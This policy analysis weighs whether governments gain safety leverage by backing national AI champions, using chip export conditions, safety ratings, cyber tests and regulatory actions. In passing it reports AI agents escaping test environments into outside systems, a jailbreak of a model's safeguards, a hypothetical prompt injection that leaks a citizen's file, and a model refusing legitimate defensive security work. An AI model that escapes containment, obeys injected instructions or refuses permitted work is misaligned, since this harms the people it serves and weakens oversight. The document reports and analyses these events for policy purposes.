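The United States has already used chips to change how champions in the Gulf run their data centres. G42, Abu Dhabi's champion, used to buy servers from the Chinese company Huawei. In 2023 its chief executive said it would phase out those purchases to reassure the US government, according to Fortune (2023). Fortune (2025) reports that G42 agreed to divest from Huawei to clear the way for a $1.5 billion partnership with Microsoft, though some Pentagon officials doubted that the company would break entirely with China.

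In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements" and said the department would monitor compliance. The two companies got the same published terms even though a Saudi state fund had founded Humain. The following January, the Middle East Institute urged the department to publish the requirements and said they would ideally cover the physical security of sites, cybersecurity and leaks of technology to restricted countries.

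In February 2026 G42 went further and built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*. Washington, rather than Abu Dhabi, had real leverage over G42's security practice, because G42 would hardly have let a foreign government monitor its data centres if it could have bought the chips without doing so.

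The July rule gave G42 and its cloud arm Core42 chips without individual licences, but only until 6 April 2027. To keep the privilege after that, they must "become U.S. companies" or apply again. The eight American companies on the list, including OpenAI and Microsoft, face no such deadline, and nor do the emirates' government agencies. The Federal Register notice excludes state-owned corporations from the agencies' permission, so state ownership alone would not get a champion its chips.

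G42 executives have since held exploratory talks about selling a majority of the company to American firms, The Next Web reports, citing Bloomberg. If the sale went ahead, Abu Dhabi would give up control of its champion to keep it supplied with chips.

American permissions expire, so Washington can ask for something new each time one runs out. This puts it in a much stronger position than Canada has with Cohere, because Canada's payments will end. Chips also age, so a company that wants to stay competitive has to keep seeking permission for new ones.

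The published conditions cover who gets the chips and who might steal or divert them, not what a model can do. Washington could also require testing of any model trained on the chips, but there is no public sign that it has done so. Abu Dhabi's champion, G42, is building a one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI, according to G42 (2025). OpenAI will decide how to test the models that run there, so G42's role in this project is closer to that of an infrastructure provider than a developer.

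The American conditions also depend on American politics. The July notice lists the emirates' help in the war with Iran as one reason for the better treatment. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, quotes Senator Elizabeth Warren's complaint that the royal behind G42 had secretly bought 49 per cent of the Trump family's crypto company. She also pointed to reported concerns about technology reaching China. Core42's chief executive, by contrast, says the new status will strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Saudi Arabia did not get the same status, so Humain still needs licences.

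Washington also limits which customers a data centre may serve. In November 2026 it tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres, according to Outlook India's *US-China AI Chip War* (2026). A champion that rents out computing power may therefore have to turn away customers its own government would accept.

### Whether foreign supply limits domestic rules

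Defenders of champions can reply that every country depends on foreign parts, and that governments can still impose safety rules. The United States needs Taiwanese factories to make its best chips, and CNAS says that no country controls every input to frontier AI. Airbus puts American engines in many of its aircraft, and European regulators still ground those aircraft when they find a fault. The EU's AI Act applies to Mistral whatever chips it uses. Nothing published about the Gulf licences would stop Abu Dhabi from making G42 wait three weeks for safety tests.

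I think chip and cloud suppliers, and their governments, have no reason to care about most rules a country sets for its own champion. A Canadian law that made only Cohere test its models would be unlikely to bother anyone in Washington. But a law that covered every developer selling in Canada would also bind OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. That law would do far more for safety, since those companies build the most capable models, but it would also be more likely to provoke American retaliation.

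In August 2025 President Trump threatened to impose tariffs and restrict exports of American chips to countries that kept digital taxes and regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. Two months earlier Canada had dropped its digital services tax after he broke off trade talks over it. That case involved trade pressure and a tax rather than chips and a safety rule, but it shows that dependence on the United States can make a government abandon a law it has already passed.

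Retaliation would also hurt the United States, because Nvidia would lose sales and other governments would have more reason to buy elsewhere. Chavez points out that the White House has offered to help partners build sovereign AI but has not promised them uninterrupted access. He argues that countries which supply part of the AI supply chain are safer than those which only buy finished systems, because everyone then has an interest in keeping the trade going. A shareholding in Cohere doesn't provide that protection, since Cohere makes nothing that Nvidia or TSMC needs.

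### What a supplier can and cannot switch off

A supplier can cut off access to a model that runs on its own servers almost immediately. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026), users in allied countries had no warning and no contractual remedy when the US order of June 2026 took Anthropic's best models offline. Protection against such a cutoff is probably the best argument for having a domestic model.

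A cloud company can quickly close a developer's account. The developer keeps its model if it has a copy of the weights elsewhere, but it may need months to find thousands of other chips. If CoreWeave shut Cohere out during a training run, Cohere would have to pause the run, but its customers at Merritt could carry on.

An embargo on new chips takes much longer to hurt a champion. Machines already in a data centre keep working, though the supplier can withhold spare parts and software updates. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no "kill switch". The champion falls behind because it cannot add new chips while the leaders' training costs, by Epoch AI's estimate, more than double each year.

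A supplier cannot switch off a model that already runs on its owner's hardware. The Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the public model Apertus to translate confidential documents, and CNAS reports that the adapted model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout. Ticino would still have its translator even if every American company stopped dealing with Switzerland. Cohere's customers can also run its models on their own machines. Woodward and Rogoyski think that smaller countries can realistically control how models run, what data they use and which rules govern them, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace.

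Running models this way protects customers from a foreign government, but it also makes a dangerous model harder to withdraw. Cohere could disable a faulty model on its own servers within hours, but it would have to ask these customers to delete or update their copies. Open-weight releases create a similar problem, though Cohere would at least know which customers to contact.

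## How state-backed AI firms handle safety and whether it matters

If public money makes AI developers more careful, state-backed companies should compare well with others on what outsiders can check: the safety commitments they sign, the policies they publish and the tests they allow. Canada bought its shares in Cohere too recently to have changed any of this, but France has held shares in Mistral since 2023, and Abu Dhabi has backed its developers for longer.

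### Promises, frameworks and tests

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies made voluntary safety commitments, and a few more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025), a study for SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how AI companies manage risk, found that twelve developers had published one and six signatories had not. The other main public promise is the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, whose safety chapter covers the most advanced models. The European Commission lists Mistral and Cohere as signatories of the code.

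The table covers seven developers with state money or state owners. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a Beijing company partly owned by the investment funds of several Chinese cities. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII) belongs to the Abu Dhabi government and publishes the Falcon models. "None known" means there is no public record, though a company may have given testers access privately.

| Developer | Seoul commitments | EU code, safety chapter | Published framework | Outside testing before release | Published results on serious harms |
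|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | Signed | Signed | No | Three-week preview in October 2026 | Refusal rates for harmful cyber requests |
| Cohere | Signed | Signed | Yes | None known | None known |
| Naver | Signed | None known | Yes | None known | None known |
| SK Telecom | Not signed | None known | None known | None known | None known |
| G42 | Signed | Not signed | Yes | None known | None known |
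| TII | Signed | None known | No | None known | None known |
| Z.ai | Signed | None known | No | Security assessment under Chinese law | None known |

France had an obvious chance to use its influence. It hosted the summit that set the deadline, its public investment bank owned shares in Mistral, and its officials used the event to promote the company. But Mistral published no framework, and reviewers were still asking for one in July 2026. Either French officials didn't press Mistral to publish one or the company refused.

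Abu Dhabi's record is also mixed. G42, which has private shareholders such as Microsoft, published a safety framework, while TII, which the government fully controls, did not. In South Korea, Naver published its framework in 2024, a year before the science ministry chose it for the national model contest, so the ministry's support cannot explain the framework. The ministry also chose SK Telecom's team, although the company had not signed the Seoul commitments.

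Mistral came closest to the kind of outside testing a government might want. *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026) reports that the company released a preview of the model on 6 October and planned to publish the weights about three weeks later. Developers, cybersecurity leaders and government authorities would test the model in between, which is a sensible order for an open-weight release.

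But Mistral kept training the model during those weeks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28 to 41 per cent, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). Unless Mistral sent the testers updated versions, they examined a weaker model than the one the public downloaded on 29 October. There is also no public sign that the authorities could have postponed the release.

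### Ratings from two nonprofits

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) is the broader of the two main ratings. The institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from AI, collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance, using 37 indicators. Each company's final score is an average on a scale from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+).

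Stelling and colleagues looked only at published frameworks. They scored each against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

| Developer | Champion of its home government? | AI Safety Index, out of 4.3 | SaferAI framework score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No | 2.66 | 34% |
| OpenAI | No | 2.28 | 33% |
| Google DeepMind | No | 2.01 | 20% |
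| Meta | No | 1.32 | 21% |
| Z.ai | State investors | 0.88 | No framework |
| xAI | No | 0.65 | 16% |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.47 | No framework |
| Mistral | Yes | 0.33 | No framework |
| G42 | Yes | Not rated | 24% |
| Magic | No | Not rated | 11% |
| Naver | Until January 2026 | Not rated | 10% |
| Cohere | Yes | Not rated | 8% |

Mistral came last in the index, with an F in five areas and a D- in the sixth. The Future of Life Institute says that Mistral's leaders consistently play down the risks of advanced AI and that the company's models do poorly on safety benchmarks.

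Cohere's framework scored lowest of the twelve. It leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, and AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, because Cohere considers research into those risks immature. The rating had been available for ten months when Ottawa bought its shares, yet none of the commitments Ottawa published involves improving the framework.

G42's third place is weak evidence that state backing improves safety, because SaferAI helped G42 write the framework that SaferAI's researchers then scored. G42 also published the framework while it was seeking American chips, so a wish to reassure Washington could explain the decision to publish as well as any pressure from Abu Dhabi could.

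### What a rating of documents misses

Both ratings depend on what companies choose to publish. The Future of Life Institute says it often cannot tell poor transparency from poor practice, and cannot judge how well a company protects its weights from theft. Five companies completed its questionnaire, but Mistral did not. Under the EU code, signatories send their frameworks to the Commission's AI Office rather than to the public, so Mistral may have a framework that no outside reviewer has seen.

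A company can also have a good safety framework and bad safety practices. xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without the usual report on them, according to Stelling and colleagues. Their method checks whether a framework sets a danger threshold, so a company can score well even if its threshold is far too high. Signing the code is also weak evidence of good practice, since xAI signed only the safety chapter, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, and still got an F in the index.

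Tests of the models themselves can give different results. MLCommons rated a 2024 Mistral model "Very Good", the second-highest of five ratings, on a French-language benchmark that covers hazards such as weapons and child abuse (*Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)*). But it tested the model with a filter on its answers, which someone who downloads only the weights doesn't get.

The scores are also becoming outdated. The index closed before Mistral released Large 4, and SaferAI updated its own ratings in July 2026, after the paper came out.

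### Whether state backing predicts anything

Among the twelve developers with published frameworks, G42, Naver and Cohere average 14 per cent and the other nine average 21 per cent. That gap could easily be due to chance. The three rank third, eleventh and twelfth, and three developers drawn at random from the twelve would have a combined rank at least that bad about one time in seven.

Accounting for company size weakens the case against champions further. Stelling and colleagues name 18 companies that made the Seoul promise. Six are state-backed (Mistral, Cohere, Naver, G42, TII and Z.ai), and three of those kept it, compared with nine of the other twelve. But eight of those nine are technology giants or very well-funded laboratories. Of the four smaller companies that were not national champions, only Magic, a Californian start-up, published a framework. The state-backed firms did better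 than private firms closer to their size, although one more framework from the smaller companies would have made the rates equal.

This sample is too small to show whether state backing makes a developer more or less careful. The line between state-backed and private companies is also blurred, because Gulf sovereign funds own shares in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. The index's top three companies also make the strongest models, so capability predicts the ratings better than state backing does. These companies can afford large safety teams, and their models get the most attention from testers and lawmakers.

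### How far behind the champions are

Companies in the United States and China have developed virtually all of the world's top-ranked models, according to CNAS. Among companies elsewhere, Mistral has narrowed the gap most. Its Large 4 model scored 41 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, compared with 60.9 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. Mistral also published blind comparisons of code in which human graders preferred Large 4's answer to that of Claude Opus 5.5, another Anthropic model, only 22 per cent of the time.

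Its previous flagship, Mistral Large 3, was much further behind. FlowHunt, a software company that republishes scores from the independent tester Artificial Analysis, lists it at 9.3 points on a general index and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 56.

Large 4 performs roughly as well as other open-weight models. It beat the Chinese model GLM-5.3 by one point on Terminal-Bench, and human graders preferred its code to that of three leading Chinese models. Maier (2026), in *Le Chonk on the Scales*, calls it "mid-pack". LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that Artificial Analysis's tests exposed weaknesses in programming but supported Mistral's claims about cybersecurity.

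Training compute is another rough measure. Mistral trained Large 4 on about 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips for around two months. Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, so 60 days at full speed would be about 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If Mistral achieved a third of that, it used about 1.7 × 10<sup>25</sup>. That is well below California's frontier threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>, but above the 10<sup>25</sup> at which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Large 4 has therefore probably brought Mistral under the EU law's heavier duties, which France had tried to keep out of the law.

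South Korea's state-funded models are smaller. The same method gives an estimate of about 3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations for SK Telecom's A.X K1, less than a fifth of Large 4's total. LG's K-EXAONE, from another team in the government's contest, scored 32 on Artificial Analysis's general index in January 2026, when the best American models scored about 50.

Neither Cohere nor SK Telecom currently builds anything close to the frontier, though the new public money may change that. Cohere sells models that customers can run cheaply on their own machines. Its Command A, from 2025, had 111 billion parameters, about a tenth as many as Mistral's Large 4, and needed only two chips to run. Mistral's charts comparing Large 4 with its rivals on coding and cybersecurity include no model from Cohere or South Korea.

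### Cyberattacks

Those who doubt that champions matter say that the gravest risks come from the most capable models. A government test supports them for the hardest attacks. In July 2026 British and American officials tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Woodward and Rogoyski report these results:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control through recent flaws in a browser's code, out of 41 | 0 | About 20 |
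| Average progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 | Step 28.5 |
| Complete attacks on that network, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The testers switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would not get the same performance. Still, an attacker who needs a new way into a well-defended system would gain far more from a stolen or unprotected frontier model than from any national champion's model. Influence over Cohere would not reduce that risk.

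Easier attacks are different, because an attacker can try again. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre put the cost of one full attempt on a similar simulated network at about £65. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts would therefore cost about £650 per successful break-in, and one that succeeds two times in three would cost about £100. Both are cheap for a criminal. This assumes that defenders don't notice the failed attempts, and the centre found that current models are noisy, which makes them easier to detect. But the AI-assisted attacks that Woodward and Rogoyski describe mostly exploited unpatched software and default passwords, and owners who neglect those may not be watching for intruders either.

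So a champion's open-weight model could contribute to real attacks without being at the frontier. Large 4 probably could, since it scores 51 per cent on Artificial Analysis's Cyber Index, ahead of Kimi K3's 41. The index measures how well a model finds, reproduces and repairs flaws, and an attacker needs to do the first two.

Even so, delaying Large 4 would have prevented little. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, called it the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own chart puts two Chinese models above it, with scores of 56 and 57 per cent. Criminals could have used those instead. A delay would prevent more if Chinese developers stopped publishing their weights, which Stock says future export controls might cause. Mistral would then have the most capable open models, and a French veto over their release could matter a great deal.

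Mistral's high refusal rate is limited evidence that its safeguards prevent misuse. The company says that Large 4 refuses 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate it measured among open models. By the same measure Kimi K3 refused 94 per cent, yet the government testers found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A model that refuses an openly criminal question may still carry out an attack presented as a task. Anyone who downloads the weights can also train the model to stop refusing.

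Defenders need these models too. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the platform's security team asked Anthropic's models for help. The models refused much of the work, Nolan reports, and the team switched to an open model from Z.ai. A European hospital under attack might prefer Mistral's model. This is a good reason to have a domestic developer, but it also gives the government a reason to want fewer refusals, which makes it less likely to demand strict safeguards.

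### A failure in a government system

National champions matter more for risks within government, because officials use their models. In June 2025, Cohere signed agreements with Canada and Britain to bring AI into government services (BetaKit, *Cohere bringing AI into public sector through partnerships with Canadian, UK governments*). The British agreement also covers possible uses in defence.

Suppose a benefits office uses a champion's model to read letters and update claims. A fraudster hides an instruction in a letter, and the model follows it and sends him another person's file. This attack can work on models behind the frontier, and weaker models may be easier to fool. Making the world's most capable model safe wouldn't protect an office that uses a different one. A government that could make the champion test for such attacks before each model update would reduce this risk to its own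 citizens.

The benefits office may not be able to pass that duty to the company, however. ConductAtlas, which analyses companies' terms, says the documentation for Mistral's Medium 3.5 makes organisations that deploy the open weights primarily responsible for safety measures, so the office would have to install its own filters and run its own tests. Officials could examine the model's answers but not its training data, which Mistral doesn't disclose. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* gave the company zero for explaining how it acquired the data. The Swiss public model Apertus is easier to investigate because it came with its data-preparation scripts.

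France's influence over Mistral could also affect other countries. Of the 25 government-backed model projects that name the model they started from, 14 used Meta's Llama, and Mistral's models were the next most common, according to CNAS. A flaw in one of Mistral's models could therefore reach several governments' systems. Better testing in France would protect those governments too, although they have no say in it.

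The benefits office still provides most of its own protection. It can keep the model from opening files unrelated to the letter it is handling, and require a clerk to approve anything that leaves the building. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that much near-term cyber risk lies in how organisations deploy and contain AI, which organisations can control without owning a developer. If the office needs something from the supplier, it can write that into the contract, and it could ask the same of a foreign company. A national champion's advantage is that its engineers are nearby and may get security clearance more easily.

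### People who can judge foreign models

A domestic developer also trains researchers. According to Franzen, Mistral says its science team has grown from three researchers to about 300, and some of them now know from experience how a trillion-parameter model learns and where its safeguards fail. If a few moved to a government testing body, they could help it find out whether an American model gives attackers real help. That would be useful even if Mistral never reached the frontier, because testing a model takes much less computing power than training one.

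Governments can also recruit AI safety experts from outside national champions. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, came from DeepMind, and David Krueger, one of its founding research directors, is an academic. Both had worked in Britain, and the government didn't need to own a stake in their employers to recruit them. A country without a company like DeepMind has a stronger case for funding a developer, but it could also fund doctoral places and computing time at universities.

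Cohere's agreement with Canada includes joint research with the Canadian AI Safety Institute on practical risks and security safeguards. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, has also registered to lobby the federal government about providing AI expertise to the institute's team, according to BetaKit. The institute may learn a lot from Cohere's engineers about how to test whether a foreign model helps with cyberattacks, but it would need people from outside the company to test Cohere's own models.

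## What governments have achieved without owning a stake

In June 2026 the US government took the world's leading AI model off the market three days after its launch, though it owned no shares in the company that built it. Governments without a stake have also used purchasing, informal requests, law and testing to influence AI developers. Some of these tools changed a company's behavior within days. In one dispute, however, a government used its purchasing power to try to make a developer drop restrictions.

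### An export order that switched off two models

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving either version to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), so it switched off both versions for everyone within hours.

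Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that the two sides disagree about how serious this was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor flaws. In one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, but every other model Anthropic tested could do the same, including its own weaker models and China's Kimi K2.7.

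Over the next eighteen days Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, to block the technique. The classifier blocks it more than 99 per cent of the time but also stops more harmless coding requests than before. On 26 June the department let selected US organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the order. Public access to Fable 5 returned the next day.

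Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to its most important models and their safeguards, quickly report serious ways to bypass those safeguards, provide staff and computing power for joint research, and help write a common industry standard.

If Sacks is right, the government had leverage, because Anthropic did under orders what it had refused to do on request. But by Anthropic's account, an attacker could have got the same help elsewhere, so the fix probably removed little danger. Anthropic's promise of early access may matter more because it covers the period before release, whereas Cohere has publicly promised only to keep working with the Canadian institute. However, Anthropic can abandon the promise, and it had already been working with US officials on testing for nearly two years.

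The department also seems to have made little use of its own testers. US officials and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that a person close to the company said the government had approved the release. The US testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Commerce Department, which issued the order three days after the launch. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

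The order may not have been lawful. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the department relied on powers over emerging technologies and over goods that might reach foreign military intelligence. The department had never treated remote access to a model as an export, and its published advice since 2009 had suggested that remote access was not one. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the order. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that lawmakers doubted the department had that power.

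The dispute also harmed foreign customers. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, says the shutdown hurt the people who defend computer systems. Woodward and Rogoyski report the French president's warning that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. They compare the order with American control of GPS satellite navigation, which Washington could deny to others in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China all paid for their own systems. CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* likewise predicts that strict controls will push buyers towards other suppliers, even inferior ones. Each export order may therefore reduce the number of foreign customers the United States can cut off later.

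### Requests with an order behind them

On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to only about 20 companies at the government's request. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI had been showing the model to officials for a month and had not expected such tight limits. CAISI ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

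This closely resembles the earlier example of a company that wants to launch while testers need three more weeks. OpenAI had a finished model and wanted a wide release, but it waited. It had said that a limited launch was not its preferred way to release models, so it probably would not have chosen the delay itself. It also wrote that such a process should not "become the long-term default".

The White House denies that OpenAI needed permission. An official told Axios that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies" (*Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6*, 2026). President Trump's executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licences for AI models and sets up a voluntary scheme in which companies can give the government up to 30 days of early access (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI called the limited launch the best route to a wider one. It had just seen the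 Commerce Department shut down a rival's models, so a short delay must have seemed minor. The request probably worked because the government could have followed it with an order, and a government without that power should not expect the same response.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency, according to a New York Times report summarised in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) also reports a request to pause and says it is unclear whether every company complied. *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the agency has since disputed these accounts.

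Anthropic and OpenAI answered publicly in a joint statement on 5 December (Anthropic, 2026). They said that researchers at each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, and had promptly told the government. Both companies had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and decided not to publish their methods. They announced no pause and argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

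It is hard to tell how much of this the government caused. OpenAI's chief research officer reportedly told staff in mid-November to stop using the company's AI on mathematical problems whose solutions could break encryption. The NSA may have prompted that instruction, or the company may have been cautious on its own, since any company would have reasons to keep such a discovery quiet.

The cryptography case is better evidence about what governments can learn without owning shares. According to VandeHei, the companies and the administration had been talking privately since the summer, months before the public knew. The NSA had no director on either company's board, but it had staff who could understand the findings. Most governments would lack such staff whether or not they held shares.

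VandeHei also reports that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, Washington has more influence over releases than its public rules suggest. But outsiders cannot check how often the administration acts for safety reasons, and Congress never set the rules it applies.

### A customer that wanted fewer limits

The Pentagon used its position as a customer to push in the opposite direction. According to the law firm Willkie (2026), the Pentagon demanded "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's AI model, Claude, while the company wanted limited exceptions. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reports that the disputed uses were mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. Defence secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company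 a supply-chain risk, which shuts it out of military contracts.

Hegseth made two designations under different laws, so Anthropic had to challenge them in two courts. A federal judge in California blocked one designation on 26 March, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). In August the California court found that this designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November 2026. But on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the court found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision.

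In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major panel rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

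After nine months of this pressure, there is no public sign that Anthropic has dropped either restriction. It could hold out because it had other customers and could sue. A small company that depended on military contracts might have given in.

A government that controlled the board would not have needed to blacklist anyone, because its directors could have voted to remove the restrictions. So a stake large enough to make a company test more carefully may also be large enough to make it build weapons it considers unsafe. Safeguards raised a similar problem in the court case, where the majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A military customer may worry that a developer able to stop misuse could also interfere with its operations.

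### European law

The EU can regulate AI companies that no European government owns. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine their providers. The maximum fine is 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month.

Suppose waiting three weeks for testers to finish would cost a company 0.1 per cent of its yearly turnover, and launching early would break the law. The maximum fine would be thirty times that loss, so waiting makes financial sense if managers think the chance of that fine is above about 3 per cent. In the earlier example, the ministry's threat needed a 10 per cent chance of being carried out when $200 million was still to be paid, and a higher chance after each instalment. The EU's maximum fine does not shrink over time, and it rises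 with the company's turnover. But the AI Act requires developers to evaluate their riskiest models without requiring them to wait for a national institute, so a three-week delay might not be compulsory.

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. By mid-October the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models, according to a Euronews story that The Next Web summarised. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

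Neither company is known to have changed its testing because of the Commission. Some lawyers think the Act's research exemption covers the tests that went wrong. Leicht expects Washington to push back against any EU rule that becomes a real burden, and an investigation of the two leading American developers will test his prediction.

European rules may also have less effect elsewhere than supporters hope. Schwab and colleagues summarise both sides. One argues that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for European customers only. The other points out that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model itself, so making a separate version for each market would be expensive. A finished safety test or a better safeguard would probably benefit users in every country. A delay is easier to limit to Europe, since the company can launch in the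 United States first.

### Testing without power to stop a release

Britain's AI Security Institute can test a company's models without owning shares in it, but it cannot make the company act on the results. Its work on Fable 5 before launch depended on Anthropic's consent. Because developers can fix what testers find before release, outsiders may never learn how much difference the institute made.

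Its assessment of Kimi K3 with CAISI is easier to follow. Moonshot, the Chinese developer, released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two institutes published their results on 23 July. K3 scored 32 per cent on a test of exploiting recent browser flaws, against 24 per cent for the best earlier open-weight model.

One week was enough to produce a useful warning, and defenders learned what to expect a few days before the weights were due. This suggests that a short delay before a release can be worthwhile, but neither institute could impose a delay on Moonshot. Anyone with enough computing power can now run the model.

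British testers also depend on the US government for access to models. The June order covered every foreign person and at first made no exception for allies, so as written it would have required the institute's foreign staff to get a licence to keep testing Fable 5. A country that relies on testing alone can therefore lose access to a dangerous model when its officials most want to examine it.

### How the tools compare

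| Action | What the company did | How fast | Aim | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Withdrew both; added a classifier; promised earlier testing | Hours to withdraw, 18 days to settle | Preventing cyberattacks and foreign military use | Voluntary promises; the order is gone |
| Request to limit GPT-5.6 | Held back the wide release | 13-day delay | Testing before release | Nothing binding |
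| Reported request to pause cryptography research | Restricted access to findings; announced no pause | Weeks | Protecting encryption | Too early to say |
| Pentagon designation of Anthropic | Went to court; no known change to its limits | Nine months so far | Removing the company's restrictions | One designation stands |
| EU questions under the AI Act | No known change | About two months since the questions | Safe testing and containment | The legal duties |
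| British and American tests of Kimi K3 | Published the weights | One week to a public result | Measuring cyber risk | A public warning |

The fastest tools created the fewest lasting rules. The Commerce Department could act within hours because it needed neither a public standard nor a hearing, but that also means nobody knows what would trigger the next order. In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) criticizes Washington for having no standard way to evaluate a model's risks or choose a proportionate response. The EU is slower, but its duties are written down and apply to future models as well as the current one.

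Anthropic has asked for something between the two. It believes a government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in statute, and says the June order did not meet that standard. Anthropic has just lost its best product, so it has obvious reasons to prefer more process. But clear rules would also help governments, because companies could prepare for tests in advance.

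### Whether only the developer's home country can act

These tools may be of little use to Canada or Britain, since the three that worked fastest belong to the United States, where Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters. Woodward and Rogoyski write that "whoever produces the frontier controls the frontier."

The objection is right about the fastest tools. Canada cannot use its export controls to switch off Fable 5, and the NSA's requests have force because American law backs them. However, the EU can fine a developer with no European headquarters, and the British institute tested both an American and a Chinese model. The Dutch government also gained power over ASML through export licences, without owning shares in it, although ASML is Dutch and sells something nobody else makes.

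Other governments have mostly not tried to bind model developers. Schwab and colleagues looked for provisions in twenty jurisdictions covering four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, banning dangerous uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. Sixteen jurisdictions had provisions in at least three areas. Eleven covered all four, but only five had more than one provision in each area. These counts include guidance and strategies, and most provisions are not binding.

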